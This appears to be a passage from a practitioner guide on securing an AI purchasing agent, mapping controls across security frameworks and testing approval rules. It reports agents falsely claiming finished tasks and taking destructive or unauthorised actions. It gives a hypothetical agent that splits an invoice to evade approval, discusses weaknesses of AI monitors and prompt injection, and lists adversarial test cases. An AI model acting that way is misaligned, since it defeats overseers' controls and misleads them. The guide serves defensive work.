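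The evidence supports caution. *Agents of Chaos*, a research report on agents in realistic deployments, describes eleven case studies in which agents obeyed people who didn't own them, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the system's state contradicted this. These case studies show that such failures happen, but not how often.

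These concerns apply most to a company that relies on the agent's good behaviour or the agent's own reports. A cap in the payment system works the same way however the model behaves. The decision therefore depends on how much of the possible harm ordinary software can limit. It can limit much of the harm from payments to known accounts, but much less of the harm from an agent that negotiates contracts, because a cap can't screen out bad clauses. For contract negotiation, the company would do better to follow the agencies.

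### Harm without an attacker

Suppose the purchasing agent, which nobody has attacked, is told to clear all overdue invoices by Friday. It finds that payments over €5,000 wait for approval, so it splits a €9,000 invoice into two payments of €4,500.

The joint guidance treats misaligned agent behaviour as a security matter, giving the example of an agent that must maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. In OWASP's list, Sotiropoulos and colleagues include misalignment, concealment and self-directed action under ASI10. By contrast, *ISO/IEC 27090* concentrates on deliberate attacks, according to IsecT.

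NIST's documents differ in whether they cover problems that arise without an attacker. Its draft taxonomy of attacks on AI, by Hamin and colleagues, classifies attacks by features such as the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST's planned overlays start from that taxonomy, so the agent overlay may have little on problems that don't involve an attack. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, does cover actions that nobody instructed, such as unauthorised financial transactions.

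There is a reasonable case for the narrower view. Attacks need different tests from accidents because attackers adapt to defences, and a standard that covered every kind of failure would be long and vague. The sources differ mostly in scope, but this becomes a practical conflict when the company has to decide who investigates the split invoice. If security handles only attacks and accounts handles only errors, each team may leave the invoice to the other.

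The purchasing company should give both attacks and self-inflicted failures to the security team, at least at first. The same controls stop both. The approval rule adds up a payee's requests over seven days, so it would hold the second €4,500 request whether or not an attacker caused it. The team also may not be able to tell the cause from the log for some time. Each incident record can have a field marked "attacker", "no attacker" or "unknown" to guide the follow-up. After an attack, the company calls the bank and looks for other targets. After a self-inflicted failure, it examines the agent's instructions and any recent change of model.

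### Using one AI model to police another

Agents can work faster than people can watch them, which makes it appealing to have another model monitor them. The joint guidance recommends a second agent that checks new tasks against policy, redundant agents that validate each other's outputs, and approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions.

Other advice suggests this is risky. NSA treats even a vetted component's output as untrusted. It describes security proxies that inspect MCP traffic as still maturing and urges caution in using them where data is sensitive. Mascellino reports that the NCSC's August advice is not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework. The joint guidance itself warns that one compromised agent can exploit consensus mechanisms.

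The value of a second model depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each of two checking models misses 10% of fraudulent requests. If their mistakes are independent, both miss:

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, which is plausible for similar models reading the same email, both miss:

0.10 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 5.5%

If both models make identical mistakes, the figure is 10%, and the second model adds nothing. The company won't know how correlated their mistakes are unless it tests both models on the same attacks. Even a single checking model may add little. In the experiments on delegation between agents, an off-the-shelf model blocked far fewer attacks than a plain list of permitted operations did.

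A workable compromise is to let a model stop or delay an action but never approve one. A false alarm then takes about four minutes of an approver's time, while a false approval could cost thousands of euros. Although this is more cautious than the agencies' advice on moderate-stakes actions, it still departs from that advice, so it belongs in the list of conflicts.

### Which baseline the sources assume

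Each publisher leaves out safeguards it expects the reader to have already, and these differ by publisher. In its outline, NIST assumes the moderate baseline from SP 800-53B, CIS assumes its own Controls, and the agencies list their prerequisites in an appendix. A NIST overlay may also include an enhancement without its base control because NIST assumes the base control is already in place.

Combining one publisher's additions with another's baseline can leave gaps. A company that uses the CIS Controls and later adopts a NIST overlay could miss safeguards that NIST left out as obvious and CIS never required.

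None of the sources is wrong here, so the company doesn't have to choose between them. It should list the ordinary safeguards that its twelve controls depend on and check each one on the systems the agent interacts with. For example, the purchasing company may have a tested incident response plan, but if the last exercise predated the agent, nobody has practised suspending the agent's payments, and the company should practise this before launch.

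### Whether the developer, vendor or operator must act

A company that buys agents and follows the joint guidance's audience labels literally would miss important safeguards. The part mainly for developers and vendors contains the approved list of tools and the advice to restrict an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. The registry that determines which agents get access is in the part mainly for developers. But only the operator knows which tools and agents it has approved.

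NSA divides the work differently. Some of its recommendations are for people who build MCP software, but it says a company can add most of them with standard components such as proxies and sandboxes. So an operator that finds a weakness in a vendor's server may be able to put a safeguard in front of it without waiting for the vendor.

The company can assign each part of a control to whoever can change it. For control 4, the developer writes the function that blocks unapproved tools, the vendor ships it switched on, and the purchasing company maintains the list of approved tools. If the vendor has to act, the company needs a contract term and a way to check the result. If the vendor refuses and no outside safeguard is enough, the company has to accept the risk or choose another product. Someone inside the company should be responsible for each control, because the company bears the loss even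 when an outsider does the work.

### Three decision rules

Always choosing the strictest source can weaken a safeguard, although it is the simplest rule to apply and is easy to defend after a loss. For example, the agencies recommend human approval before any high-impact action, and a nervous team could put every payment in that category. An approver with only seconds for each payment would probably miss a fraudulent one. Sometimes no source is the strictest. More detailed logs, for instance, help investigators but also give a thief more data to steal.

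Under another rule, binding requirements take precedence and everything else is optional. This keeps costs down but can leave the company open to attack. If the bank's terms require two approvers for transfers above €50,000 and no other binding document mentions agents, the company could let the agent make the payment the attacker wants, €4,000 to an account it had never used before.

The third rule is to decide according to risk and record the reasons. Several publishers allow for this. NIST's overlays will be optional, and according to *Cyber roundup*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, the NCSC's August advice is to consider an agent's autonomy and the organisation's appetite for risk. The weakness of this rule is that people can use it to justify the decision they already wanted.

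For example, a manager might propose removing approvals because the agent has run for three months without a fraud. At 200 payments a day, that is about 13,000 payments. If each has the same independent chance *p* of being fraudulent, the highest rate reasonably consistent with seeing none is the one that solves:

(1 − *p*)¹³'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / 13,000 ≈ 0.00023

Over a year of 50,000 payments, that rate would produce 11 or 12 frauds. The clean record is much weaker evidence than it sounds, and weaker still if attackers haven't yet noticed the agent or if any fraud went undetected.

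The purchasing company combines the last two rules by treating binding requirements as the minimum and deciding the rest according to risk. If it departs from a stricter voluntary source, it records why, and someone who doesn't benefit from the departure has to accept the risk. This takes more work than either simple rule, so it makes sense to keep the full record only for conflicts that could cause serious loss.

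### The decision record for the purchasing agent

*NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes three levels of autonomy in the NCSC's advice: the agent suggests and a person acts, the agent acts with a person approving each step, or the agent acts alone. The company's options include a mixture of these levels and having no agent. The staff times assume 200 payments a day and four minutes per check, the illustrative figures used earlier.

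| Option | Within the agencies' limit? | Staff time per day | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule software pays invoices that match an order; no agent | Yes | Time to type in free-text invoices | Typing errors and false invoices that match an order |
| The agent prepares payments and a person checks and makes each one | Closer, but the agent still reads financial records | More than 13 hours | Tired staff repeat the agent's mistakes |
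| The agent requests payments and people approve those that the approval rule holds | No | About 2.5 hours | False invoices from established suppliers |
| The agent pays alone | No | None | Any fraud that fits within the payment caps |

The company prefers the third option, but calculating that option's remaining risk in euros reveals two gaps in the approval rule. An established supplier could bill for goods it never delivered and receive up to €5,000 every seven days, or about €260,000 a year, without anyone approving a payment. An attacker who took over the agent's software could send €500 by instant transfer to each of the company's 400 established suppliers, or €200,000 in all. The money would go to real suppliers, but recovering it would be slow. The company adds a condition for each gap.

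- **Decision:** From January 4, 2027, the purchasing agent may request payments under the approval rule. Until then it handles 20 long-standing suppliers, and a person approves every payment.
- **Conflict:** *Careful Adoption* (May 1, 2026) limits agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This task is neither. NSA and CIS recommend safeguards for such uses.
- **Binding requirements:** The bank requires two approvers above €50,000, and the rule meets this. The insurer has confirmed in writing that the policy covers payments an agent requests.
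- **Options rejected:** Fixed-rule software, because half the suppliers send free-text invoices. Checking every payment, because the company can't spare the staff. Payment without approval, because the possible loss is too large.
- **Reasons:** The database refuses changes to bank details, and the payment system enforces every limit without relying on the model.
- **Added conditions:** The payment system holds any request that would take payments above the value of the order. It also holds instant transfers once the day's unapproved total reaches €7,000, the most that the expected 14 transfers of up to €500 could need. Accounts staff compare payments with delivery records every month.
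- **Residual risk:** A dishonest supplier with a large enough open order could receive up to €25,000 in a month for goods it hasn't delivered. A compromised agent could send €7,000 a day in instant transfers to existing suppliers until someone stops it.
- **Disagreement:** The head of security wanted a person to approve every payment until the review.
- **Risk accepted by:** The finance director, on December 1, 2026. The purchasing manager proposed the agent and can't accept the risk.
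- **Review date:** March 1, 2027, or sooner if the NCSC publishes its formal guidance, the model changes or anyone asks to raise a limit.

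## Counting coverage and finding gaps

The finished matrix has 72 cells, one for each of the twelve controls under each of the six sources. Coverage is the percentage of a stated list that a source addresses under a stated scoring rule. Total coverage in this matrix can be 100% under one rule and 26% under another.

### Counting by column and by row

Under the loosest rule, a cell counts as covered if it contains a record of any kind. All 72 cells pass, so a matrix of ticks would show complete coverage, even though NSA's cell for human approval records only a danger.

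A more useful first count excludes "risk only" records and includes a cell if the source matches at least one part of the control, closely or partially. A second count includes a cell only if the source closely matches every part.

| Source | Controls with any support | Controls with a close match |
|---|---:|---:|
| OWASP agent list | 12 | 8 |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | 11 | 9 |
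| NSA MCP sheet | 10 | 0 |
| CIS Controls and guides | 12 | 2 |
| NIST SP 800-53 | 12 | 0 |
| ISO/IEC 27001, with 42001 | 12 | 0 |
| Total, out of 72 | 69 (96%) | 19 (26%) |

Counting the same cells by row gives the number of sources behind each control:

| Control | Sources with any support | Sources with a close match |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1. Agent inventory and owner | 6 | 1 |
| 2. Distinct identity and short-lived credentials | 6 | 2 |
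| 3. Least privilege checked at each action | 6 | 2 |
| 4. Approved tools | 6 | 3 |
| 5. Vetted suppliers and components | 6 | 2 |
| 6. Authenticated communication between agents | 6 | 2 |
| 7. Untrusted input | 6 | 0 |
| 8. Memory and context | 4 | 0 |
| 9. Human approval | 5 | 3 |
| 10. Isolation and resource limits | 6 | 2 |
| 11. Traceable logs | 6 | 2 |
| 12. Monitoring, stopping and recovery | 6 | 0 |

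NSA, ISO and NIST each have zero close matches in the column table, but for different reasons. NSA wrote only about MCP. The team judged ISO by its control titles, and had decided that a title could never count as a close match. For NIST, the team didn't count passages that cover a control only together, as AC-6 and AC-24 do for control 3. If it had, NIST would have four close matches, for controls 2, 3, 5 and 6.

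The results also depend on how the team divides the rows. Controls 7, 8 and 12 have no close match because each has several parts and no source closely matches every part. Splitting the twelve controls into their eighteen requirements gives 108 cells, of which 97 (90%) have some support and 30 (28%) have a close match. The overall percentages barely change, but NSA's coverage drops from 83% of controls with any support to 67% of requirements. Only three requirements lack a close match in any source: labelling outside text, rejecting memory entries without an approved origin, and restoring the records an agent changed.

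Anyone who reports one of these percentages should give the rule and the number of cells with it.

### Popular controls and effective controls

A row count shows how many publishers recommend a control. It contains no information about how often the control stops an attack.

Control 3 and the screening half of control 7 have identical counts. All six sources support each one, and the same two, OWASP and the joint guidance, match each one closely. But when the supplier's email arrives, the database blocks the change to the bank details however the attacker words the request, while the filter has to recognise the attack, and attackers who adapt to a filter can usually get past it. A company that budgeted by the row counts would spend the same on both safeguards.

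Low counts can also mislead. Memory has the least support of any row, perhaps because publishers have had less time to write about it, but a false note in an agent's memory about a supplier's payment terms does the same damage however many publishers warn about it.

A company may also be unable to apply a control that a source covers well. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (2026) deals with employees who use their own AI accounts at work, and separates nominal coverage from enforceable coverage. Its model assumes that a company can enforce only a quarter of the framework guidance on an account it doesn't own. With nominal coverage of about 92%, the gap is:

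1 − 0.25 × 0.92 = 0.77

The quarter is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If the company could enforce half, the gap would be 0.54. The distinction is still useful for the trial agent that someone in accounts connects to the shared mailbox. All six sources support limiting the agent's permissions, but the company may be unable to change the settings of an employee's personal account.

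### Sources that share authors and cite each other

The documents in these columns are only partly independent, so support from six of them is weaker evidence of agreement than if six groups had reached the same view separately.

NSA co-wrote the joint guidance and cites it in its own MCP sheet. NSA also cites OWASP, the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), and a paper on agent threats by Narajala and Narayan of Amazon Web Services. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners refer readers to OWASP's generative AI project and MITRE ATLAS for threat modelling.

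Other organizations also influence OWASP. According to Sotiropoulos, OWASP's public consultation on its agent list included NIST, the UK's NCSC and the Cloud Security Alliance. The NCSC later co-wrote the joint guidance. One member of OWASP's review board, a security leader at Amazon Web Services, also sits on CoSAI's board.

The team can test how much this matters by recounting one row. For control 4, approved tools, all six sources give some support, and three of them (OWASP, the joint guidance and CIS) match closely.

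| Counting method | Any support | Close match |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each document counts once | 6 | 3 |
| Documents with a shared author count as one | 5 | 3 |
| Documents linked by a shared author or a citation count as one | 4 | 2 |

The second line merges NSA's sheet with the joint guidance. The third adds OWASP to that group. NIST still counts as a separate source because the joint guidance cites NIST's work on zero trust and secure software, but not SP 800-53. NIST also wrote its control on permitted software with ordinary computers in mind, so its agreement with the agent guidance is more informative than agreement from another agent document would be.

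The third line is probably too strict. A framework can cite a document without copying it, and the agencies openly criticize some of what they cite, including ATLAS and OWASP's list for language models. The team can use the second line for most purposes and keep the third for when someone argues for a control mainly by counting its supporters.

### A study of 16 frameworks and 193 threats

The largest attempt to count coverage for agents comes from Nguyen and colleagues, whose work for a group called Crew Scaler in March 2026 responded to a NIST request for information. They scored 16 security and governance frameworks against 193 threats to systems with several agents, in nine categories. Each framework got one of three scores for each threat:

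- 1: minimal guidance, or none
- 2: moderate, indirect coverage
- 3: direct and specific mitigation.

A threat counts as covered if its score is 2 or 3. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative ranked first. The Generative AI Responsible AI Toolkit from the US Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) tied for second with ATFAA-SHIELD, the framework in Narajala and Narayan's paper.

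| Framework | Threats scoring 2 or 3 | Threats scoring 3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| CDAO toolkit | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |
| US Government Accountability Office (GAO) framework | 40.9% | 0% |

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covered 48.7%. Guidelines from the Defense Innovation Unit, another US defence body, covered the least, at 6.2%. Across all 16 frameworks, the weakest category was non-determinism (agents acting differently on the same input), with a mean score of 1.231, followed by data leakage at 1.340. Memory poisoning had the highest mean, 1.578.

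OWASP covers 126 of the 193 threats (65.3%). It directly mitigates 28 of them (14.5% of all threats), which scored 3, and indirectly covers the other 98, which scored 2. The remaining 67 threats scored 1 and don't count as covered. More than three-quarters of OWASP's coverage is therefore indirect. Counting only direct mitigation would move ATLAS from fourth place to second.

OWASP's mean score is:

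(28 × 3 + 98 × 2 + 67 × 1) / 193 = 347 / 193 = 1.798

Nguyen and colleagues combine this mean with coverage in a composite score, weighted 60% and 40%. The lowest possible mean is 1 and the highest is 3, so subtracting 1 and dividing by 2 puts the mean on a scale from 0 to 1:

(1.798 − 1) / 2 = 0.399

0.6 × 0.399 + 0.4 × 0.653 = 0.239 + 0.261 = 0.500

That is the published composite. The same steps reproduce the published scores for the CDAO toolkit (0.449) and ATFAA-SHIELD (0.445).

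The composite rewards breadth more than its weights suggest, because coverage also raises the mean. If *c* is the share of threats scoring 2 or 3, and *t* is the share scoring 3, the mean is 1 + *c* + *t*, and the formula simplifies to:

composite = 0.7*c* + 0.3*t*

A document with indirect guidance on every threat and no specific mitigation for any would score 0.700, well above OWASP's score. GAO's framework is a less extreme example. It covers 40.9% of the threats, although Nguyen and colleagues describe it as having no specific technical controls. A framework from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also covers 50.8% but contains no guidance on prompt injection.

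### Whether any framework covers most of a category

Nguyen and colleagues' results contradict their abstract, where they state that no framework "achieves majority coverage of any single category". OWASP covers 65.3% of all the threats, so it must cover more than half of at least one category.

A framework's mean score in a category can show whether it scored 2 or 3 on most of the threats there. In the identity category, OWASP averaged 2.16 over 19 threats, for a total of 41 points. That is 22 more than if every threat had scored 1. The maximum score is 3, so each threat can add at most two of those extra points, and at least 11 of the 19 must have scored 2 or 3. The last column below gives this minimum for the best framework in each category.

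| Category | Threats | Best framework | Its mean | Fewest threats it can have covered |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Identity and provenance | 19 | OWASP | 2.16 | 11 |
| Injection | 7 | OWASP, CDAO and ATLAS | 2.14 | 4 |
| Memory poisoning | 16 | OWASP | 2.12 | 9 |
| Trust exploitation | 34 | ATLAS | 2.09 | 19 |
| Workflow architecture | 16 | ATLAS | 2.06 | 9 |
| Agent-tool coupling | 21 | OWASP | 2.00 | 11 |
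| Timing and monitoring | 12 | ENISA | 1.83 | 5 |
| Data leakage | 34 | CDAO | 1.71 | 12 |
| Non-determinism | 34 | CDAO | 1.68 | 12 |

In six of the nine categories, the best framework covers more than half the threats even on the least favourable assumption. The abstract may have meant direct mitigation, or the average across all 16 frameworks, but those would be different claims. A security manager who read only the abstract could wrongly conclude that no existing framework is much use.

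### How far to trust the threat list

Nguyen and colleagues used a generative model to identify about 1,700 candidate threats from an 86-chapter technical description of agent systems. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI then reviewed the candidates for accuracy and relevance, and the team revised or removed the weak ones. The 193 scored items are broader headings, many of which group several candidates.

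Prompting a model is a good way to get a long list of threats quickly, and some of the entries are valuable, such as the approval request that runs automatically if nobody answers before Monday. But the prompts required the model to explain how each threat differed from known risks to single systems. This biases the list towards unfamiliar threats, which older frameworks are bound to miss.

The scoring weights every item equally, and the review didn't rank the threats by how common or harmful they are. Non-determinism, data leakage and trust exploitation have 34 items each and together make up 53% of the total. Injection, the category that covers the supplier's email, has seven items, or less than 4%.

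Five items scored 1 for all 16 frameworks, and Nguyen and colleagues treat these items as the most urgent gaps. Three concern specialised planning methods that the purchasing agent is unlikely to use. Another is called "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks". A framework can hardly contain a specific safeguard for unspecified risks, so this item shows a gap in the list rather than in the frameworks.

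The scores are harder to check. Scoring 16 frameworks against 193 threats takes 3,088 judgements, and the paper doesn't say who made them or how often two raters agreed. Most of the coverage figures depend on the distinction between "minimal" and "moderate, indirect", and two careful readers could easily disagree about it.

Like the matrix, the averages across frameworks treat related frameworks as independent. Four of the 16 frameworks come from US Department of Defense offices concerned with AI policy, innovation and information systems. NSA co-wrote another three, NIST published two, and Narajala was an author of two. Counting each of these groups once would leave nine sources.

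*MCP-38* (2026), a taxonomy of threats to MCP, rates the coverage of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as "None" because the framework doesn't list operational threats. Nguyen and colleagues gave it 48.7%, but they also included NIST's companion taxonomy of attacks. Both ratings can be reasonable, since each depends on the rules used for scoring as well as on the framework.

The purchasing company can use the 193 items to look for risks its team has overlooked. It shouldn't copy the 65.3% score into its matrix, because that score is for a suite of five OWASP documents and the company's OWASP column contains only one. The other five columns don't correspond to any of the frameworks in the study.

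### Counts from AIUC-1 and AEGIS

A mapping between two documents can also serve as a gap analysis. OWASP's crosswalk to AIUC-1, published on May 25, 2026, maps the certification standard's requirements to OWASP's ten agent risks in both directions. It finds eight gaps that AIUC might close by adding requirements or widening existing ones. OWASP's summary names five themes among them:

- the identities of agents
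- limits that contain an agent while it runs
- monitoring of the system's architecture
- signed proof of where components came from
- schema controls, which check that data has the expected structure.

The first four correspond to controls 2, 10, 12 and 5 in the purchasing company's list. If a supplier offers an AIUC-1 certificate, the company could ask for separate evidence on those controls. It should first check which version the certificate covers, because AIUC released a new one on July 15, after the crosswalk, and may have closed some of the gaps. Comparing a framework with OWASP's list also can't reveal anything that OWASP missed.

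The research and advisory firm Forrester has published counts for AEGIS, its own framework of 39 controls for AI agents. All 39 controls map to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and to ISO/IEC 42001. Thirty-four (87%) map to OWASP's list for language models, 29 (74%) to the EU AI Act and 21 (54%) to MITRE ATLAS. Fifteen controls map to all five.

Forrester's "coverage" percentages are the shares of AEGIS controls that cite each framework. The 100% for ISO means that every AEGIS control cites something in the ISO standard, and 29 of the citations are to a single clause, on operational planning and control. The percentages don't show how much of the NIST or ISO frameworks AEGIS omits, so they don't establish Forrester's conclusion that a programme aligned with AEGIS is also aligned with those frameworks.

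All twelve controls in the purchasing company's matrix cite ISO/IEC 27001, which is 100% coverage in Forrester's sense, but together they cite only 20 of the standard's 93 reference controls, or 22%. A customer who asked whether the company covered ISO/IEC 27001 would want the second figure, and would also need to know that the matches are partial.

Forrester has a commercial interest in AEGIS. It offers clients the mapping report and guidance sessions, and it promoted its own conference on the same page as the counts. The counts may well be accurate, but a buyer should ask for the individual mappings before relying on them.

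### Deciding what an empty cell means

For this purpose, a cell is empty if a control, or a lettered part of one, has no supporting passage from a source. The fault may lie in the source, in the mapping or in the control set. The team can work through these steps in order:

1. **Check that someone has read the source.** If the reviewer saw only a summary or a list of titles, mark the cell "not fully read". ISO's blank for labelling outside text belongs here until someone opens the licensed standard.
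2. **Check the source's scope.** If the subject falls outside it, write "outside scope" and move on. NSA's blank for an emergency stop belongs here.
3. **Search again, in different words.** A second person should look through the introductions and appendices as well as the recommendations. If they find a supporting passage, the gap was in the mapping.
4. **Test the wording of the control.** If most of the row is blank or partial, see whether the control names one method where the sources recommend several. If a fairer wording would match them, the gap is in the control set.
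5. **Record what remains as a gap in the source.** Note whether the source describes the danger. Then decide whether the company needs the control anyway.

Step 3 could change one of the cells on memory. The joint guidance has "risk only" in the row on rejecting memory entries without an approved origin. But it recommends validating and sanitising "all agent inputs", and elsewhere it describes how data from memory enters the model's context. CIS has a partial match in the same row for similar advice. The two reviewers should recheck the cell. If they accept the passage as support, the any-support total rises from 69 to 70.

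A threat can also look uncovered because a source spreads it over several headings. *MCP-38* finds that a "rug pull", in which an approved tool later changes its behaviour, falls into several of OWASP's agent categories but matches none precisely. A reviewer looking for one matching heading might leave the cell empty. That would wrongly suggest the company has no control for the threat, when the pinned tool versions and descriptions under control 4 of its matrix deal with much of it.

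Step 4 applies to the labelling half of control 7. Labelling is only one way to follow the broader advice from OWASP and the agencies. The company could reword the control to cover other methods and would probably gain two close matches. It accepts the lower count and keeps the present wording because a tester can see whether a label is there.

NSA's cell for human approval ends at step 5. NSA lists poor approval workflows among its concerns, so approval is within its sheet's scope and the gap is in the sheet itself. The company keeps control 9, which three other sources closely match.

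Outsiders have sometimes already found a framework's gaps. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) lists threats that OWASP's guide for multi-agent systems didn't cover. For example, an agent that has to check messages from several others with different roles can become confused. The purchasing company could face this threat if it adds more agents, but it would first need to check whether OWASP's later agent list covers it.

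To find controls that are missing altogether, the team goes through each source and lists the recommendations it hasn't attached to any control. Empty cells don't show these gaps, because a missing control has no row. One such recommendation is NSA's advice to check the parameters of every tool call. The matrix places it near control 7, but that control covers text going to the model, while parameters go from the model to a tool. A payment request with a negative amount could pass every test for control 7. Schema controls, the last item in OWASP's list of gaps in AIUC-1, address the same weakness.

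Control 3 can cover this without a thirteenth row, because it already makes the receiving system compare each request with an approved list, which for payments includes a maximum amount. The team adds a line to control 3's settings field requiring the list to give the permitted type and range of every parameter, and moves NSA's passage to that row.

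## Showing that the controls work

The matrix so far contains only source support. To get operating evidence, the purchasing company has to test each of the twelve controls in its own systems. Here are the steps for control 3, which blocks any action outside the agent's current task:

1. Name an owner. The database administrator can change the permission lists, so she is responsible for the control.
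2. Place the control at a point in the system. The check happens at the gateway, between the model and the supplier database.
3. Define a test. While the agent is processing an invoice, a tester uses its account to request a change of bank details.
4. Set the pass condition before the test. The gateway refuses the request, the bank details stay the same and the log records the refusal.
5. Keep the record, with the date, the tester, the request, the result, and the versions of the agent, model and settings.
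6. Schedule a repeat, in this case every three months and after any change to the model, the tools or the permission lists.

The tester has to check the bank details directly because faulty software can report that it refused a change and make the change anyway. For repeat tests, SC Media's *Inside the OWASP Agent Security Regression Harness Project* (2026) describes an OWASP project for writing test scenarios and checking whether an agent fails against known threats.

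### Deciding where a control belongs

Step 2 takes the most thought, because many recommendations don't specify where in the system to apply them. In April 2026, Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposed a method for this. The user takes an objective from a standard, rewrites it in seven parts, judges whether software can enforce it while the agent runs, assigns it to a layer of the system, and names the evidence and the owner. For control 9, human approval, the seven parts could be:

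- Actor: the purchasing agent
- Action: requesting a payment
- Resource: the company's bank account
- Condition: the approval rule requires a person's approval
- Decision: hold the payment and send it to an approver
- Evidence: the approval record
- Owner: the accounts manager

*Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) offers four questions for deciding how to check a rule. Can software observe the event the rule covers before or as it happens? Is the rule precise enough to automate? Can software step in early enough without defeating the task? Can someone later reconstruct what happened from the records? If the answers to the first three are yes, the rule can run as a live check. If only the last is yes, the company should rely on audits afterwards.

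Koch also uses a procurement agent as a worked example. A rule that purchases above €5,000 need approval scores high for live enforcement, but a requirement that supplier rankings be fair scores low, so Koch assigns it to system design, periodic audits and human review.

The €5,000 rule also shows how turning a recommendation into a rule can lose part of its meaning. A recommendation to require approval for "high-impact" actions should cover a €4,000 payment to an unknown account, but a rule that checks only the amount would allow it without approval. Koch recognises this danger and includes fidelity to the original objective among the things an evaluation should measure.

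Neither method has been tested on a working agent. Koch relied on public summaries of the ISO standards, and Koch and Wellbrock synthesised 24 sources without running experiments. Their questions are useful in a design meeting, but there is no evidence yet that companies using them have safer agents.

### Designed, installed and effective

A control is well designed if following it would prevent the harm it targets. It is installed if the live system enforces it, and effective if it prevents that harm in practice, including when someone tries to get around it.

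A control's design, installation and effectiveness can fail separately. Before the company added its check against order values, the control had a design fault, because a dishonest supplier could have collected €5,000 a week however well the software enforced the approval rule. If someone switches the rule off for maintenance and forgets to switch it back on, the fault is in the installation. If approvers click through requests without reading them, the control is well designed and installed but ineffective.

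*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, October 2026), a maturity model, grades the strength of evidence separately from the quality of the safeguard. The last column below applies its levels to the approval rule. The company counts as the developer because it configured the rule itself.

| Level | Kind of evidence | Example for human approval |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nobody could assess it | No record |
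| E1 | Documentation | The written rule |
| E2 | Code or configuration | An export of the payment system's settings |
| E3 | The developer's runs, checked for integrity | The company's own tests |
| E4 | A published test suite that anyone can rerun | A public set of test payments |
| E5a | The assessor's sandbox | An auditor's tests on a separate copy |
| E5b | Tests independent of developer and assessor | Tests by another outside firm |

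AgentStripes rates 40 capabilities of one released version of an agent and awards up to seven stripes. An agent can't earn more than two stripes unless actual runs demonstrate its main safety behaviours. One reason is that an approval step can exist in the code but be switched off by a setting in production.

Naik and colleagues applied the model to 30 public code repositories, with language models as judges. Seventeen agents got one stripe and one got two. The other 12 got no definite level because the judges hadn't seen the necessary files. 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same when the judges assessed the same evidence again, but only 11 of 22 did when they saw a different selection of evidence.

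The trial used only code and documentation, so it didn't test the levels that depend on runs, which matter most here. Naik and colleagues also revised the rules after seeing early results, and they advise against using a stripe level as evidence of compliance or as a reason to accept an agent. The purchasing company can still use the labels, which prevent a settings export from being mistaken for a test result.

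### Testing human approval

The company needs four kinds of evidence for control 9. It can collect three before the agent starts working under the approval rule on January 4, 2027.

The **written rule** states the payment limits, who may approve, how the system adds up payments over seven days, and what happens when nobody responds. A reviewer works through cases on paper. For example, a payment of €4,000 to an account first paid ten days ago should need one approver. The finance director signs and dates the version that passes.

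To check the enforcing configuration, a reviewer who doesn't administer the payment system exports its live settings and compares them with the rule line by line. The export should show that the agent's account isn't in the approver group and that unanswered requests expire without payment. The reviewer also lists every other account and tool that can release money.

Sampling the payment logs can start only once the rule is in use, because a person approves every payment during the pilot. At the illustrative rate of 200 payments a day, the first 20 working days would produce about 4,000 payments, of which about 720 should have waited for approval.

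The reviewer starts from the bank's list of outgoing payments, because the approval log would omit any payment that skipped approval. Software can recalculate which of the 4,000 payments needed approval and flag any of those that lack it. A person then opens 100 of the 720 at random and checks that an authorised approver approved the same account, amount and invoice before the money left. The sample passes if all 100 meet this test.

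The log can also show careless approval. If the company expects each check to take four minutes and most take six seconds, reviewers are probably signing off without really checking.

**An adversarial test.** The tester uses a copy of the payment system with the live settings, then makes a few small attempts on the live system, with the money going to an account the company owns. The attempts include:

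- an email claiming that the finance director has already approved the invoice
- a €9,000 invoice split into two requests that arrive at the same moment
- a change of bank account after approval
- a request left unanswered over a weekend.

The test passes if no payment leaves without the required approvals. The tester should also send payment requests directly from the agent's account, because if the model ignores a malicious email, the payment system never receives a request and the approval rule goes untested.

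The approvers need a test too. Suppose the company puts 20 false requests into the queue over a month, with a safeguard that cancels any that are approved, and the approvers reject 17. They have missed 15% of the false requests, even though the software worked perfectly. With so few trials, the true miss rate could reasonably be as high as 34%.

### What a test with no failures shows

Suppose a tester makes 100 independent attempts and all of them fail to get an unapproved payment through. The calculation used for three months of payments without a fraud also gives the upper bound here, at 95% confidence, on the chance *p* that an attempt succeeds:

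(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.03

The test is consistent with an attack success rate of up to about 3%. For any large number of trials without a successful attack, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials. Showing a rate below 1% takes 299 such trials.

The number of real trials is often smaller than the number in the report:

| What the report says | Real trials | Upper bound |
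|---|---:|---:|
| 100 different attacks, all of which reached the payment system | 100 | 3% |
| 20 different attacks, each repeated five times | As few as 20 | 14% |
| 100 random payments, of which 18 needed approval | 18 | 15% |
| 100 malicious emails, of which 8 led to a payment request | 8 | 31% |

The second row is relevant to AgentStripes, whose specification for testing resistance to prompt injection requires at least 20 cases, each repeated at least five times, with no failures. Repetition helps catch a model whose behavior varies between runs, but if each attack gives the same result every time, the 100 runs amount to only 20 independent trials.

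If one of 100 attempts succeeds, the upper bound rises to about 4.7%. The company should fix the fault and run the whole set again. Deleting the successful attempt and reporting only the 99 that failed would make the control look better than it is.

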